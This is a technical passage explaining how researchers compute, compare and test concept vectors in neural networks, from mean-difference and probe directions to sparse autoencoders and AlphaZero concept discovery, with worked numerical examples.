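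In an image classifier, the researcher can either average the activations over all positions in the picture or keep each position's activations separate. If they are kept separate, the vector can represent "stripes on the left" rather than "stripes". This can happen by accident if the stripes are usually on the left in the example pictures. Nicolson and colleagues did it deliberately to test whether a classifier treats a concept the same way wherever it appears.

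Concept vectors from different layers are not interchangeable. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if adding one at an earlier layer has the same effect as adding the other at a later layer, for every input. They argue that concept vectors can't meet this standard. For example, a rectifier between the two layers sets negative values to zero. Adding 1 to a neuron's activation before the rectifier raises the output by 1 if the activation was 2, but doesn't change it if the activation was −3. No single vector at the later layer can reproduce both effects. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend computing vectors at several layers before drawing conclusions about the network.

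### Five ways to compute the direction

Let aᵢ be the activation vector for example i, and let tᵢ be the example's label, which is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The average activation vectors are ā₊ for examples with the concept and ā₋ for examples without it. Σ is the covariance matrix of the neurons' activations among examples with the same label. If the examples come in pairs, dᵢ is the difference between the two activation vectors in pair i.

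| Method | Formula | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | m = ā₊ − ā₋ | The fit to the activations (least squared error) when the label is the only thing used to predict them |
| Linear classifier (here logistic regression) | The w and b that maximise Σᵢ log σ(tᵢ(w · aᵢ + b)) − λ‖w‖², where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | The probability given to the correct labels, with a penalty on large weights |
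| Fisher discriminant | w = Σ⁻¹m | The squared gap between the group averages along w, divided by the variance within the groups |
| First principal component of paired differences | The v of length 1 that maximises Σᵢ (v · dᵢ)² | The total squared size of the differences along v |
| Gradient-trained vector | The v that minimises −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ), where p(yᵢ) is the probability of a desired output yᵢ after adding v to the activations | The probability of the desired outputs |

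(In the formulas, Σᵢ means a sum over examples or pairs, while Σ alone is the covariance matrix.)

The mean difference has no settings to tune. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) derives it by fitting a separate regression for each neuron, with the label as the input and the activation as the output. A classifier instead predicts the label from the activations.

Pahde and colleagues report that most CAVs are computed with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that replaces the logarithm in the table with a penalty of max(0, 1 − tᵢ(w · aᵢ + b)) for each example. The penalty is zero for examples well on the correct side of the boundary, so the direction depends mainly on examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side. Ridge and lasso regression can also be used, and they fit the labels as if they were ordinary numbers. Lasso also sets many weights to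 exactly zero.

Principal components can miss the concept when the pairs also differ in something else. Suppose three pairs give the differences (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, 0). The concept raises the first neuron by 1 every time, and the mean difference is (1, 0). But the squared differences add up to 3 along the first axis and 18 along the second, so the first principal component is (0, 1), which has nothing to do with the concept. Standard software makes this worse by subtracting the average difference first, which removes the shift that the pairs have in common. The method still works if some pairs are in the wrong order, because d and −d have the same squared projection. For the same reason, it doesn't determine which end of the axis stands for the concept, so researchers have to use the labels to decide.

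To train a vector v by gradient descent, researchers keep the network's weights fixed, add v to the activations at one layer and adjust it until the desired outputs become likely. This requires prompts and desired outputs, but no activations that contain the concept. The result depends on everything that affects those outputs. In the first section's example, the unembedding row for "stripes" was (1, 0, 1) and the row for "spots" was (0, 2, 0). Training a vector at the final stream to make the model output "stripes" instead of "spots" moves v along the difference between the rows, (1, −2, 1). Adding that difference to the stream raises the logit for "stripes" by 2 and lowers the logit for "spots" by 4, so most of the effect comes from suppressing "spots".

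A gradient-trained vector that works is only weak evidence that the network represents the concept along that direction. The vector has hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers, so many vectors may fit a handful of prompts equally well. Testing the vector on new prompts rules out some of these.

### Held-out data and random labels

High accuracy on the examples used to compute a vector means very little when there are more neurons than examples. In a layer with 768 neurons, a linear classifier can perfectly separate up to 769 examples whatever their labels, unless their activations are specially arranged. A researcher could label 200 sentences by tossing a coin and still get 100 per cent. On new sentences labelled the same way, accuracy would fall to about 50 per cent, so researchers report accuracy on examples they held back. According to Nicolson and colleagues, the classifiers behind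 CAVs typically reach 80 to 95 per cent accuracy.

The held-out examples also have to differ enough in wording from the training examples. If "wonderful" and "dreadful" appear in both sets, a classifier can score well by recognising those two words. A fairer test would use other words of praise and complaint, or reviews that express an opinion without such words.

Control tasks measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from recognising individual words. Suppose a probe distinguishes nouns from verbs. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains another probe of the same kind to predict these labels. This control probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. If the first probe scores 97 per cent on held-out sentences and the control probe scores 95 per cent, the first probe's accuracy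 could come almost entirely from memorisation. If the control probe scores only 60 per cent, the activations probably encode the difference between nouns and verbs in a form that is easy to read. More flexible probes are better at memorising, which is one reason to prefer linear ones.

These checks concern detection. Two vectors can both pass them and still point in quite different directions.

### Filters and patterns

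*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) explains that a classifier's weights can be large at places that have nothing to do with the brain function being studied. This can mislead a surgeon, for example, who needs to know where a function originates to decide where to remove brain tissue. The direction that best separates the examples is called a filter, and the direction in which activations shift when the concept is present is called a pattern.

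An example with two neurons shows how they come apart. The average activation is (0, 0) without the concept and (2, 0) with it, so the concept raises the first neuron by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. Within each group, the first neuron has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1:

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

The mean difference is (2, 0). If a detector has weights (1, k), its average readings for the two groups are 2 apart for any k, because the second neuron has the same average in both. But k affects the noise. The variance of the readings is 2 + 2k + k², which is 2 at k = 0 and reaches its minimum of 1 at k = −1. The two neurons tend to go up and down together, so subtracting the second from the first cancels part of the noise.

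The Fisher discriminant uses this. The inverse of Σ is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], so the discriminant is Σ⁻¹m = (2, −2), which is 45 degrees from the mean difference. The squared gap between the averages, divided by the variance, is 4 / 2 = 2 along the mean difference and 4 / 1 = 4 along the discriminant. If the noise is Gaussian and the threshold is halfway between the averages, accuracy is 76 per cent with the mean difference and 84 per cent with the discriminant.

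The discriminant is therefore the better detector, but its negative second entry does not mean that the concept lowers the second neuron. Multiplying the discriminant by the covariance recovers the mean difference: Σ(2, −2) = (4 − 2, 2 − 2) = (2, 0). Using the covariance of all the data together, which is [[3, 1], [1, 1]] when the groups are equal in size, gives (4, 0), which has the same direction. Brain researchers commonly use this second version. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for instance, applies it to recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. For a neural network, it is simpler to compute the mean difference directly.

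The filter and the pattern coincide if all neurons are equally noisy and their noise is uncorrelated. A penalty on large weights also brings them closer together. Ridge regression does this by adding a constant λ to each neuron's variance before inverting the covariance matrix. In the example, λ = 1 gives the direction (0.8, −0.4), which is 27 degrees from the mean difference, and λ = 9 reduces the angle to about 6 degrees. So two researchers with the same data and the same type of classifier can get noticeably different vectors if they choose different penalties.

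The scale of the activations also affects these vectors, as in the first section's example of the doubled neuron. If we multiply the first neuron's activations by 10, the mean difference becomes (20, 0) and the discriminant becomes (0.2, −2). The angle between them grows from 45 to 84 degrees, although the activations contain the same information. Pahde and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression without a penalty. Rescaling the neurons to a common range beforehand helps, but Pahde and colleagues note that people who compute CAVs commonly skip this step.

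### Comparing vectors with a known direction

It is usually impossible to check how close a concept vector is to the right direction, because nobody knows what that direction is. Pahde and colleagues got around this by adding the concepts to pictures themselves. They used three datasets:

- **Skin lesions:** 25,331 photographs from a collection called ISIC2019, with a printed timestamp added to 1 per cent of the melanoma pictures.
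- **Bone age:** 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, sorted into five age groups. They increased the brightness of 20 per cent of the X-rays in one group.
- **Synthetic birds:** ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. All other parts varied at random, so a classifier had to rely on that part.

The researchers trained three types of image classifier on each dataset. For each test picture, they made one version with the concept and one without, and took the difference between their activations. They measured the average cosine similarity between these differences and each concept vector. They measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it.

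In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and on all three datasets, the mean difference aligned with the known direction better than the support vector machine's vector did, although the support vector machine separated the pictures better. Both findings match the two-neuron example. The other network types and classifiers showed the same trend. Rescaling the neurons improved the classifier vectors, but they still aligned less well than the mean difference.

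The alignment test somewhat favours the mean difference, because the known direction is itself a difference between activations. Pahde and colleagues also tried the vectors in two applications, which is useful given this bias.

One test was TCAV, which measures how often a small step along a concept vector raises the score of a class. The bird classifiers had to use the defining part of each class, so TCAV should have given the most extreme result possible. With the mean difference, it did for all three networks. With classifier vectors, it did for ResNet-18 but not for VGG-16 or EfficientNet-B0. The two-neuron example above shows how such errors arise. Suppose a class score is the activation of the second neuron. The concept has no effect on that neuron, but a step along the discriminant, (2, −2), lowers its activation, so the test would wrongly indicate that the concept counts against the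 class.

Pahde and colleagues also used the concept vectors to stop the networks from relying on the timestamp or the brightness. They trained each network further, penalizing any sensitivity of its output to changes along the concept vector. They then added the timestamp or the extra brightness to every test picture and measured accuracy. A network that had learned to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma should do badly on these pictures unless the correction worked.

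| Vector used for the correction | VGG-16, skin | VGG-16, bone age | ResNet-18, skin | ResNet-18, bone age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 50% | 54% | 48% |
| Logistic regression | 37% | 63% | 60% | 74% |
| Support vector machine | 36% | 70% | 59% | 73% |
| Mean difference | 69% | 75% | 73% | 67% |

The mean difference was much better on skin lesions. On bone age, it was slightly better for VGG-16 but worse for ResNet-18, possibly because other relevant signals are correlated with brightness. Correction with the mean difference also lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on skin pictures without timestamps from 84 to 76 per cent, compared with 82 or 83 per cent after correction with the two classifier vectors. For sticking plasters, which appear in some of the original ISIC2019 photographs, the choice of vector made little difference to accuracy. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier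 vectors for detecting whether a concept is present.

### Correlated concepts

The mean difference averages out noise unrelated to the label, but not other concepts that tend to occur with the one we want. Suppose stripes shift the activations by (1, 0) and animals shift them by (0, 1). If 80 per cent of the striped pictures show an animal but only 20 per cent of the others do, the mean difference for stripes is (1, 0.8 − 0.2) = (1, 0.6). This is 31 degrees from the true direction, and collecting more pictures with the same proportions of animals won't reduce the angle.

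In this case, a classifier can come closer than the mean difference to the true direction. If each neuron also has independent noise with variance 0.04, the Fisher discriminant is (25, 3), which is 7 degrees off. It gives the second neuron little weight because each group includes pictures with and without animals, which makes that neuron an unreliable guide to stripes. The advantage of the mean difference in the experiments by Pahde and colleagues may therefore not hold on every dataset.

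The best remedy is to choose examples in which animals are equally common with and without stripes. If that isn't possible, one can try to separate the vectors afterwards. If half of all pictures in the example are striped, the mean difference for animals is (0.6, 1) by the same reasoning, and its cosine similarity to the vector for stripes is 0.88. Turning the two vectors away from each other by equal amounts until they are perpendicular gives the correct directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

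Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, do something similar for many concepts at once. They start from mean differences and adjust all the vectors together to minimise

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how well the vectors explain the activations. Each row of C is one concept vector, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair if the vectors have length 1. The identity matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second term is zero only when all the vectors are perpendicular. α sets the weight of this term. Researchers can also give extra weight to particular pairs they want to separate.

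They tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled with 40 attributes, and on synthetic birds whose beaks and tails they had correlated. The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular, with only a small loss in average AUC. The effect differed between concepts; on one network, "pale skin" became easier to detect and "young" became harder. Setting α too high made the vectors perpendicular but much worse at detecting their concepts.

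Erogullari and colleagues added the vector for "wearing necktie" to the activations of a network that generates faces. The original vector added a necktie but also moustaches and eyeglasses, which often appear with neckties in the CelebA dataset. The adjusted vector added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face. The evidence is a few example pictures.

They also ran a more controlled test with a classifier for blond hair. They put a timestamp on 40 per cent of the pictures of blond people and only 0.5 per cent of the others, so the classifier would learn to rely on it. A white box appeared in half of the pictures with a timestamp and in 10 per cent of those without. They then removed the timestamp's component from the classifier's activations as it ran. Using the original vector improved accuracy slightly on pictures with timestamps but reduced it sharply on clean ones,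 while the classifier did well on both with the adjusted vector.

The method needs labels for the concepts that cause the confusion, so it can't correct for a correlation that nobody has noticed. It also assumes that the right directions are perpendicular. In CelebA, the vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" are very similar. Part of this similarity may come from a correlation in the data, but smiling also raises the cheeks and often opens the mouth, so a smiling vector that is perpendicular to the other two may leave out part of what a smile is. Whether two vectors are perpendicular also depends on the scale of each neuron, as with the unembedding rows in the previous section.

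### Vectors from the nearest pairs

A concept vector can also be computed from the examples where two concepts are hardest to tell apart, instead of by averaging over all examples. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, looks for pairs of activation vectors, one from each concept, that lie close together across the boundary between the concepts. He scales the difference within each pair to length 1 and finds the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to these differences. SAND's calculation is similar but uses pairs of matching texts instead of the nearest pairs.

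Walker compared these boundary vectors with CAVs in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept. A vector from 8 to 0, for example, should describe how to turn an 8 into a 0. In almost all cases, a small step along the boundary vector raised the target digit's logit and lowered the original digit's logit more than a step along the CAV did. When Walker added the vectors for two successive changes of digit, the sum was closest to the vector for the direct change more often with boundary vectors than with CAVs.

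These concepts were the classes the network had learned to distinguish, so vectors across the boundaries between them should strongly affect its outputs. The results may not hold for a concept such as "striped", which has no output class. The method also depends on a small number of borderline examples, some of which may be mislabelled. In a larger network trained on photographs, Walker found fewer pairs of these examples in later layers, which increases the risk of overfitting, though he reports that the vectors there still described the concepts well.

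### From a word to a picture

A demanding test of a concept vector is whether it works on a kind of input that was not used to compute it. In January 2026, Wybitul and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 3 4B, a language model that accepts text and images. They computed a vector for a word such as "Jupiter" by taking its activation vector and subtracting the average over 100 other words, which is a mean difference with only one positive example. They then tested whether the vector corresponded to pictures of the same thing.

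To find out, they started from a plain grey image and used gradient descent to change it until its activations had a high cosine similarity to the word's vector. This alone tends to produce meaningless patterns that only that model responds to, so they built the image from components at many resolutions, and randomly shifted it and added noise during optimization. They then showed the result to a different model, GPT-5, told it the category and had it guess what the picture showed.

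The researchers did this for over 100 concepts at seven of the model's 34 layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70 per cent of the seasons, half of the activities and 30 per cent of the celebrations. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. Recognition dropped sharply for nearly all categories at layers 15 and 20, and only partly recovered after that. Earlier studies had found that text and images align only in the middle and late layers.

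The hints inflate some of these figures. Guessing among the four seasons would be right about a quarter of the time, and without hints GPT-5 reliably recognised only the animals. Some images also contained words describing the concept instead of a picture of it. Wybitul and colleagues didn't count how many, so part of the result may reflect a link between a word and its printed form.

A smaller experiment with real photographs avoids both problems. Wybitul and colleagues computed vectors for "apple" and "orange" and compared them with the activations for 100 photographs of each fruit. In the early and late layers, each vector was more similar to photographs of its own fruit than to photographs of the other. In the middle layers, roughly 15 to 22, both vectors were more similar to random noise than to any photograph. InternVL 3 8B, another model of the same kind, had no such gap in the middle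 layers, either with the fruit or with generated images of animals, so the gap may be specific to Gemma. The gap also doesn't show that words and pictures are unrelated in those layers, since the search for an image can fail even when a suitable image exists.

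## Finding concept vectors without labels

Methods that need labelled examples can only find concepts that somebody thought to label. If a classifier recognises basketball pictures mainly by the players' jerseys, a researcher who computes vectors only for balls, hoops and wooden floors will miss this. Unsupervised methods first search the activations for directions that recur across many inputs. A person or another model then names each direction by looking at the inputs with the highest readings.

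### Clustering pieces of pictures

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE, an early method of this kind, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. They applied it to 100 of the 1,000 classes that the image classifier Inception-V3 had learned. For each class, ACE works as follows.

1. Take 50 pictures of the class and divide each into 15, then 50, then 80 segments. Large segments tend to contain whole objects, and small ones textures.
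2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full picture, run it through the network and record its activation vector at one late layer.
3. Group segments with similar activation vectors, and discard those far from the centre of their group.
4. Use TCAV to rank the groups by their effect on the class score.

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of such methods, treats the centre of each group as its concept vector.

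The groups made sense to people. When about 30 participants saw six segments, one of them from a different group, they picked out the odd one 99 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for concepts labelled by hand. Naming the groups was harder, and on average 56 per cent of participants used the most common word for a group or a synonym.

ACE also found the jerseys, which ranked above the ball as a sign of basketball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 training pictures of the class and found a jersey in 48. To check the rankings, they removed the top five concepts from pictures that the network had classified correctly, and the network then misclassified more than 80 per cent of them. They also pasted examples of each class's top four concepts at random places on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still chose the right class more than 80 per cent of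 the time. Both tests changed the pixels and did not edit the activations directly, so they show that the network relies on what the segments contain, but not that it uses the group centres as directions.

### Splitting activations into parts

A segment that shows a wheel on grass has to go into one ACE group or the other. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoided this by treating each activation vector as a sum of concepts. Their method cuts random rectangular crops from pictures and stacks the crops' activation vectors into a table A, with one row per crop and one column per neuron. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to A:

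minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how strongly the concepts are present in one crop. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative entries in U or W. It suits layers that end in a rectifier, because their activations are never negative either. If the vector for "wheel" is (1, 0, 1) and the vector for "grass" is (0, 1, 1), a crop with activations (2, 1, 3) contains "wheel" at strength 2 and "grass" at strength 1.

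CRAFT uses pictures that the network assigned to a class, rightly or wrongly, so it can help explain mistakes. One network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear when shovelling snow.

Late layers tend to merge different things that belong to the same class, so some of the concepts found there are hard to interpret. Fel and colleagues split such a concept into parts by taking the 10 per cent of crops where it is strongest and repeating the factorisation on them at an earlier layer. They also tested whether CRAFT's explanations helped people predict what a classifier would do, and reported a significant improvement in two of three scenarios.

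Each vector in W describes how a concept contributes to the activations, but doesn't give a quick way to measure that concept in a new picture. Measuring it requires solving a small optimisation problem for each picture to find the non-negative strengths that best rebuild its activation vector.

### Learning two directions per concept

In the previous section, noise made the filter that best detects a concept differ from the pattern, which is the shift the concept causes. The two also differ whenever the concepts' directions overlap, even without noise.

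Suppose concept 1 shifts the activations along s₁ = (1, 0) and concept 2 shifts them along s₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If we read concept 1 by taking the dot product with s₁, an input that contains only concept 2 gets a reading of 0.6. The filter w₁ = (1, −0.75) fixes this, since its dot product is 1 with s₁ and 0 with s₂. But if we want more of concept 1, s₁ is the better vector to add. Adding w₁ to the activations lowers the reading from concept 2's filter, (0, 1.25), by 0.94, while adding s₁ leaves that reading unchanged.

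In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) therefore learn both a filter and a pattern for each concept, without labels. They call the filter the decoding direction and the pattern the encoding direction. They apply the method to image networks, where each position in the image has its own activation vector.

The first part of the method trains hundreds of linear detectors together, without specifying what each should detect. Training only pushes each detector's output towards a clear yes or no, with few detectors responding at any one position and no detector responding almost everywhere or almost nowhere. The second part estimates each detector's pattern by multiplying its filter by the covariance of the activations, much as in the two-neuron example of the previous section. Here the covariance includes only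 positions where the detector responds. A position that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so using all positions would mix "not a tree" into the vector for "car".

These two parts could still produce directions that the network doesn't use. To prevent this, Doumanoglou and colleagues add a third training goal. They shift the activations to a point where every detector is at its decision threshold, and adjust the directions so that the network's class prediction there is as uncertain as possible. They reason that if every concept the network uses is ambiguous, it should have no basis for favoring any class.

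The method recovered every filter and pattern almost exactly on artificial data with three concepts and eight dimensions. This was a favourable test, because the researchers generated the data from the same model of concepts and noise that the method assumes.

The true directions in a trained classifier are unknown, so for real networks the researchers tested whether each filter matched its pattern. They altered the pixels of a picture containing the concept to increase the filter's output, and recorded the direction in which the activations moved. For about 90 per cent of the patterns, the cosine similarity with this direction was above 0.7. Two random directions in a layer with hundreds of neurons would have a similarity close to zero. However, 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so many of the patterns may be only rough estimates.

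The researchers also used *Network Dissection* to name the detectors. In a 512-neuron layer of ResNet-18, 414 single neurons and 407 learned filters matched a label. The filters covered 269 different concepts, compared with 204 for the neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder is the best-known unsupervised method for language models. Like CRAFT, it rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, each scaled by a strength. It can learn more directions than the layer has neurons, as superposition requires. It learns a filter for each direction, so measuring the strengths takes only one matrix multiplication and a rectifier.

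Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper about what sparse autoencoders are good for, give the usual form. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of strengths z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU is the rectifier, and the three vectors b are constants that the autoencoder learns. Each row of W_enc is a filter. The matching column of W_dec is the direction that the decoder adds in proportion to the strength, so we can write the second line as

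x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Apart from the constant, this is the formula for the linear representation hypothesis. The strengths z₁, z₂ and so on are called features, and the decoder directions d₁, d₂ and so on are their concept vectors.

Training uses the activation vectors of a very large number of tokens and no labels. With only the goal of making x̂ close to x, the autoencoder could use thousands of meaningless directions at once. It needs a reason to use few, and the reasoning behind this is that a large collection of texts covers many concepts but a single sentence contains only some of them. Ideally, we would penalise the number of strengths above zero, as *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) writes the problem. That number changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it gradually. The standard substitute penalises the sum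 of the strengths:

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The lengths of the decoder directions also need a limit. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, without becoming any sparser.

The penalty also makes the strengths too small. Suppose one feature is active, its direction has length 1, and its correct strength is 2. If the autoencoder gives it strength z, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the strength comes out as 1.8 instead of 2. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each token, setting the rest to zero. This avoids the shrinkage, but it allows as many features for a comma as for a word with a rich meaning.

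### Naming the features

An autoencoder's output is a numbered list of directions. There are too many for people to inspect, so researchers usually have a language model name them. Peng and colleagues describe the basic procedure. The language model receives texts in which a feature is strong and texts in which it is weak, and proposes a concept that only the first group shares. To check the name, a language model marks which texts in a new set contain the concept, and the researchers measure how well these marks agree with the feature's strengths. One feature named "Byzantine Empire" in this way responded to English, French and Spanish passages about the empire. Another, from an autoencoder trained on speeches in the US Congress, responded to complaints that Congress was doing nothing.

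Concept vectors are easier to name in image models trained with captions. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on the image features of CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. It then names each vector the autoencoder finds with the word from a large vocabulary whose CLIP vector is closest.

The most famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), after training sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of the chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet. It was one of about 34 million features in the largest autoencoder. It responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and also to photographs, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the chatbot wrote that it was the bridge.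 Anthropic then released a version that mentioned the bridge in its answers regardless of the question.

This is good evidence for all three claims from the first section, at least for one feature. The photographs make it unlikely that the feature merely detects the words "Golden Gate", and the change in output was specific to the concept. But the researchers picked this vivid example from millions of features, so it is weak evidence of how good a typical feature is.

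### Do the features match the model's concepts?

Paulo and Belrose tested whether a sparse autoencoder learns the same features each time it is trained, as it should if it uncovers the concepts a model really uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), they trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting values. In one case, with about 131,000 features for a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. Autoencoders with the top-k rule were less consistent than those with the penalty on the sum. A feature that appears in only one run may still be meaningful, because there can be many good ways to divide up the same activations, but it can't be treated as part of a single correct list of the model's concepts.

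The number of features also affects what each one represents. An autoencoder with room for only one feature about dogs may learn a general "dog" feature, while a larger one may learn separate features for poodles, terriers and dogs on leads. This is called feature splitting. Because of it, the number of features is weak evidence of how many concepts the model has.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues study it together with splitting in *A Is for Absorption*. A small calculation shows why training can cause it. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" along a direction s and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction t, both of length 1. The activation for "short" is s + t, because the word also begins with S. An autoencoder with the directions s and t uses both features at strength 1, so the strengths sum to 2. If t is replaced with a direction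 of length 1 halfway between s and t, the autoencoder can rebuild s + t from this direction alone at strength √2 ≈ 1.41, which lowers the penalty while keeping the reconstruction perfect.

In the second autoencoder, the feature for "begins with S" is active for "sun" and "sand" but zero for "short". Its strongest examples all begin with S, so its name will look right, but anyone who uses it to detect words beginning with S will unknowingly miss some. The top-k rule creates the same incentive, because merging the two directions frees a place for another feature. Absorption is a risk whenever one concept implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog".

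Naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly can mislead, as it can for single neurons in image networks. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. The top sentences from one collection of texts often suggested a clear concept, but those from another collection suggested a different one for the same neuron. The same happened with directions that combined many neurons. Each collection covers only a narrow part of the language, so its top sentences can share a theme by accident. The study predates the use of sparse autoencoders on language models, but the same problem can arise with their features. A fair test of a feature's name should include texts from several sources and texts in which the feature is only moderately active.

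### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

One practical test of the features is whether they help detect concepts that we can already label. In a 2025 study summarised by Peng and colleagues, Kantamneni and others collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B and another on the features of a sparse autoencoder for the same model. They repeated the comparison with few examples, with some wrong labels, and with one answer much more common than the other. The autoencoder's features gave no advantage in any of these settings.

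Another 2025 evaluation, AxBench, tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts, using synthetic texts with and without them. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the autoencoder. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Peng and colleagues explain the detection results by saying that the features are computed from the activations and lose some information. This can't fully explain the results, because a classifier with less information can still do better if the information is in a more convenient form, especially when there are few examples to learn from. If each feature matched one concept cleanly, a classifier would need to find only one or two of them. This benefit could have appeared in the tests with scarce data,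 but it didn't.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern only tasks like detection and steering, where the researcher names a concept at the start. In other tasks, the researcher is trying to find the concept. For example, a newspaper may want to know what makes readers click on a headline. A probe can't help until somebody suggests a concept to probe for, but an autoencoder supplies a long list of candidates.

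In the position paper's main example, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on vectors that represent headlines, find the features that best predict the number of clicks, and have a language model name those features. The names give hypotheses such as "headlines about a certain topic get more clicks". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. The same five researchers wrote both the position paper and the study that introduced the method, so independent comparisons would be valuable.

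In the second example, a language model completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and others (2025) found that a feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. They confirmed this by intervening on the features. It would have been hard to think of probing for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

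Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable features do less harm in this kind of work. Once researchers have used a feature to form a hypothesis about headlines, they can label the headlines for that concept and test the hypothesis without the autoencoder. This argument is strong for false leads, but it doesn't address concepts that the autoencoder leaves out, since the list of features doesn't show what is missing. An auditor who wants to know *every* reason why a model rejects job applicants would therefore need more than that list.

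*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a small set of image classes but left out all pictures of tench, a kind of fish. The researchers then put the tench pictures back and looked for features that matched them. They conclude that sparse autoencoders may be able to learn, or at least detect, concepts they were not trained on. But they needed labelled tench pictures to choose the features, so the experiment doesn't show that someone unaware of the fish would have discovered it.

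The division between known and unknown concepts also has exceptions. Peng and colleagues mention more recent work in which sparse autoencoders did better at acting on known concepts, including a 2025 paper that reports good steering if researchers select the right features.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A network may also have learned concepts that no person has a word for. Chess is a good place to look for them, because the best programs play much better than any human and it is easy to check whether a move is good. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched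 for concepts that human players didn't already have.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Researchers compared the activations along a continuation that it rated highly with those along lower-rated ones from the same position. They used convex optimisation to find a vector with few non-zero entries whose dot product with the activations was higher for the higher-rated continuation. The only labels were AlphaZero's own ratings, so no one had to say what the good continuations had in common.

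Most vectors found this way would be useless to a human player, so Schut and colleagues filtered them for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the vector. They kept the vector only if this version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in other positions with the same concept. For novelty, they kept only vectors that activations from AlphaZero's games accounted for better than activations from human games did.

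Four grandmasters then took part in a three-phase study. They first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next, they saw AlphaZero's solutions to those positions. In the last phase, they were tested on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last phase than in the first.

Improving after so little teaching is impressive for players at this level. But the study had only four players, and all of them were taught, so there is no way to tell how much they would have improved through practice alone. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without a name or definition for any concept. Each may have learned something slightly different, and what they learned may not match what the vector represents inside AlphaZero.

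## Measuring how sensitive an output is to a concept

ACE, the clustering method in the previous section, ranked its groups of picture segments with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to test whether a classifier's output depends on a concept, for example whether its score for "zebra" depends on stripes. Detecting stripes in the activations isn't enough to show whether the score depends on them.

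### From a gradient to a score

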